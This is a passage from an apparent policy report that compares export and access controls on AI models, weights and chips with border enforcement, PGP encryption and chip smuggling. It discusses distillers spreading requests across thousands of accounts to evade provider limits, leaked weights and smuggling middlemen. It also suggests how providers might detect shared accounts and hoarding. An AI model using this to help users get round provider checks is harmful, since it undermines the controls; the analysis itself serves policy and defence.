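### A precedent for use, weights and capability

Rented computing is the closest precedent for use of a closed model. In both cases, customers send work to a provider's machines and lose access when the provider stops accepting it. Tighter enforcement on the Mexican border kept many people in the United States who would otherwise have gone home. The precedent of rented computing suggests that controls on closed models can instead remove existing users almost at once, as the June shutdown of Fable 5 did.

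It also suggests that customers will respond to a volume limit by spreading their work among several suppliers, much as distillers spread requests over thousands of accounts. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence, ending in mid-February 2027. After that, researchers can check whether Chinese companies are renting less computing or renting it in smaller amounts from more owners.

Encryption is the best comparison for weights. Migration usually rises and falls gradually, but PGP quickly went from unavailable to available everywhere, and the investigation of its author came too late to stop it from spreading. If the precedent holds, whoever runs the control will also relax it once equivalents are common. Meta did something similar when it let almost anyone download LLaMA's successor five months after the leak, though it may have planned to do so anyway. And if ordinary users behave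 as they did in the 1990s, most will stay with the official service even after the weights are public, because it is easier.

Hardware is the main weakness in the comparison with PGP, which ran on a home computer, whereas the largest models need a rack of expensive chips. Leaked weights would therefore help fewer people at first than PGP did, and the chip controls would affect who could use them.

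Foreign programmers built strong encryption from published mathematics, without copying an American product, and Chinese AI companies likewise do much of their own research. But matching a frontier model's capability is harder, because training one takes an enormous amount of computing, whereas an encryption programmer needed only skill and an ordinary computer. The chip controls are the better precedent because they restrict access to computing. They predict a delay that depends on how much computing gets through, and nothing in the migration research predicts a delay of that kind.

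If enforcement tightens in 2027 as Rhodium Group imagines, the capability lag should grow, though perhaps not for a year or so, since Chinese companies will still have their existing chips. If the American lead in computing doubles but open models stay only a few months behind, a shortage of chips was probably not what held their developers back.

### Would supply and demand have predicted the same things?

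An analyst who chooses between borders, encryption and chips as the comparison after the event will find that one of them fits. The analyst can guard against this by choosing according to features known in advance: how many people benefit from one successful evasion, whether the controller can take access back, and whether using what was obtained requires something scarce. An analyst could have answered those questions about Claude in 2024, before most of the evidence existed. But this report makes that claim with hindsight, in December 2026, so the predictions about chip rental and the capability lag are fairer tests because their results are not in yet.

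Even so, the comparison with borders may add little to basic economics. *AI Chip Smuggling Into China*, an early report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argued that smuggling might grow because Chinese demand was rising while the United States restricted supply. Smuggling did grow, and the report's argument did not depend on migration research.

The border comparison's predictions about displacement, fees and total traffic follow just as easily from supply and demand. The invented example of the city and the desert relied only on prices and what people would pay, and Gathmann's formula for smugglers' fees is itself economics. Neither the border comparison nor economics would predict the resellers' discounts.

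The predictions about lawful gates and organised middlemen go beyond a demand curve, which doesn't show whether people will come through lawful gates or around them, or whether they will hire a large business or act alone. Border research offered answers to both questions, but the AI evidence tests them poorly. The chip trade better supports the prediction about middlemen, but the cost of shipping and financing thousands of servers could explain their role even without a border.

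The border comparison does add detail about where traffic goes. It often moves to a route that already has what it needs, as with Douglas and Alibaba's second pool of accounts. Providers can look for accounts and suppliers that several groups already share. This is more practical than an economist's explanation that the smugglers and Alibaba both chose the cheapest route, which is true but doesn't help a provider guess which route that will be.

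A simple supply-and-demand account would also have failed to predict that migrants who crossed the Mexican border would stay longer in the United States. It treats each crossing as a purchase and predicts that a higher price will mean fewer migrants. An economist can explain the longer stays by adding the cost of a future trip, but the migration data made the need for that addition obvious.

The equivalent for AI models would be hoarding. People who expect to lose access may collect more answers while they can, open spare accounts, or download open weights before a ban. Nobody seems to have tested this. The next time a provider announces a stricter check, it could compare how often suspected distillers send requests before the announcement with how often they do so after it but before the check begins.
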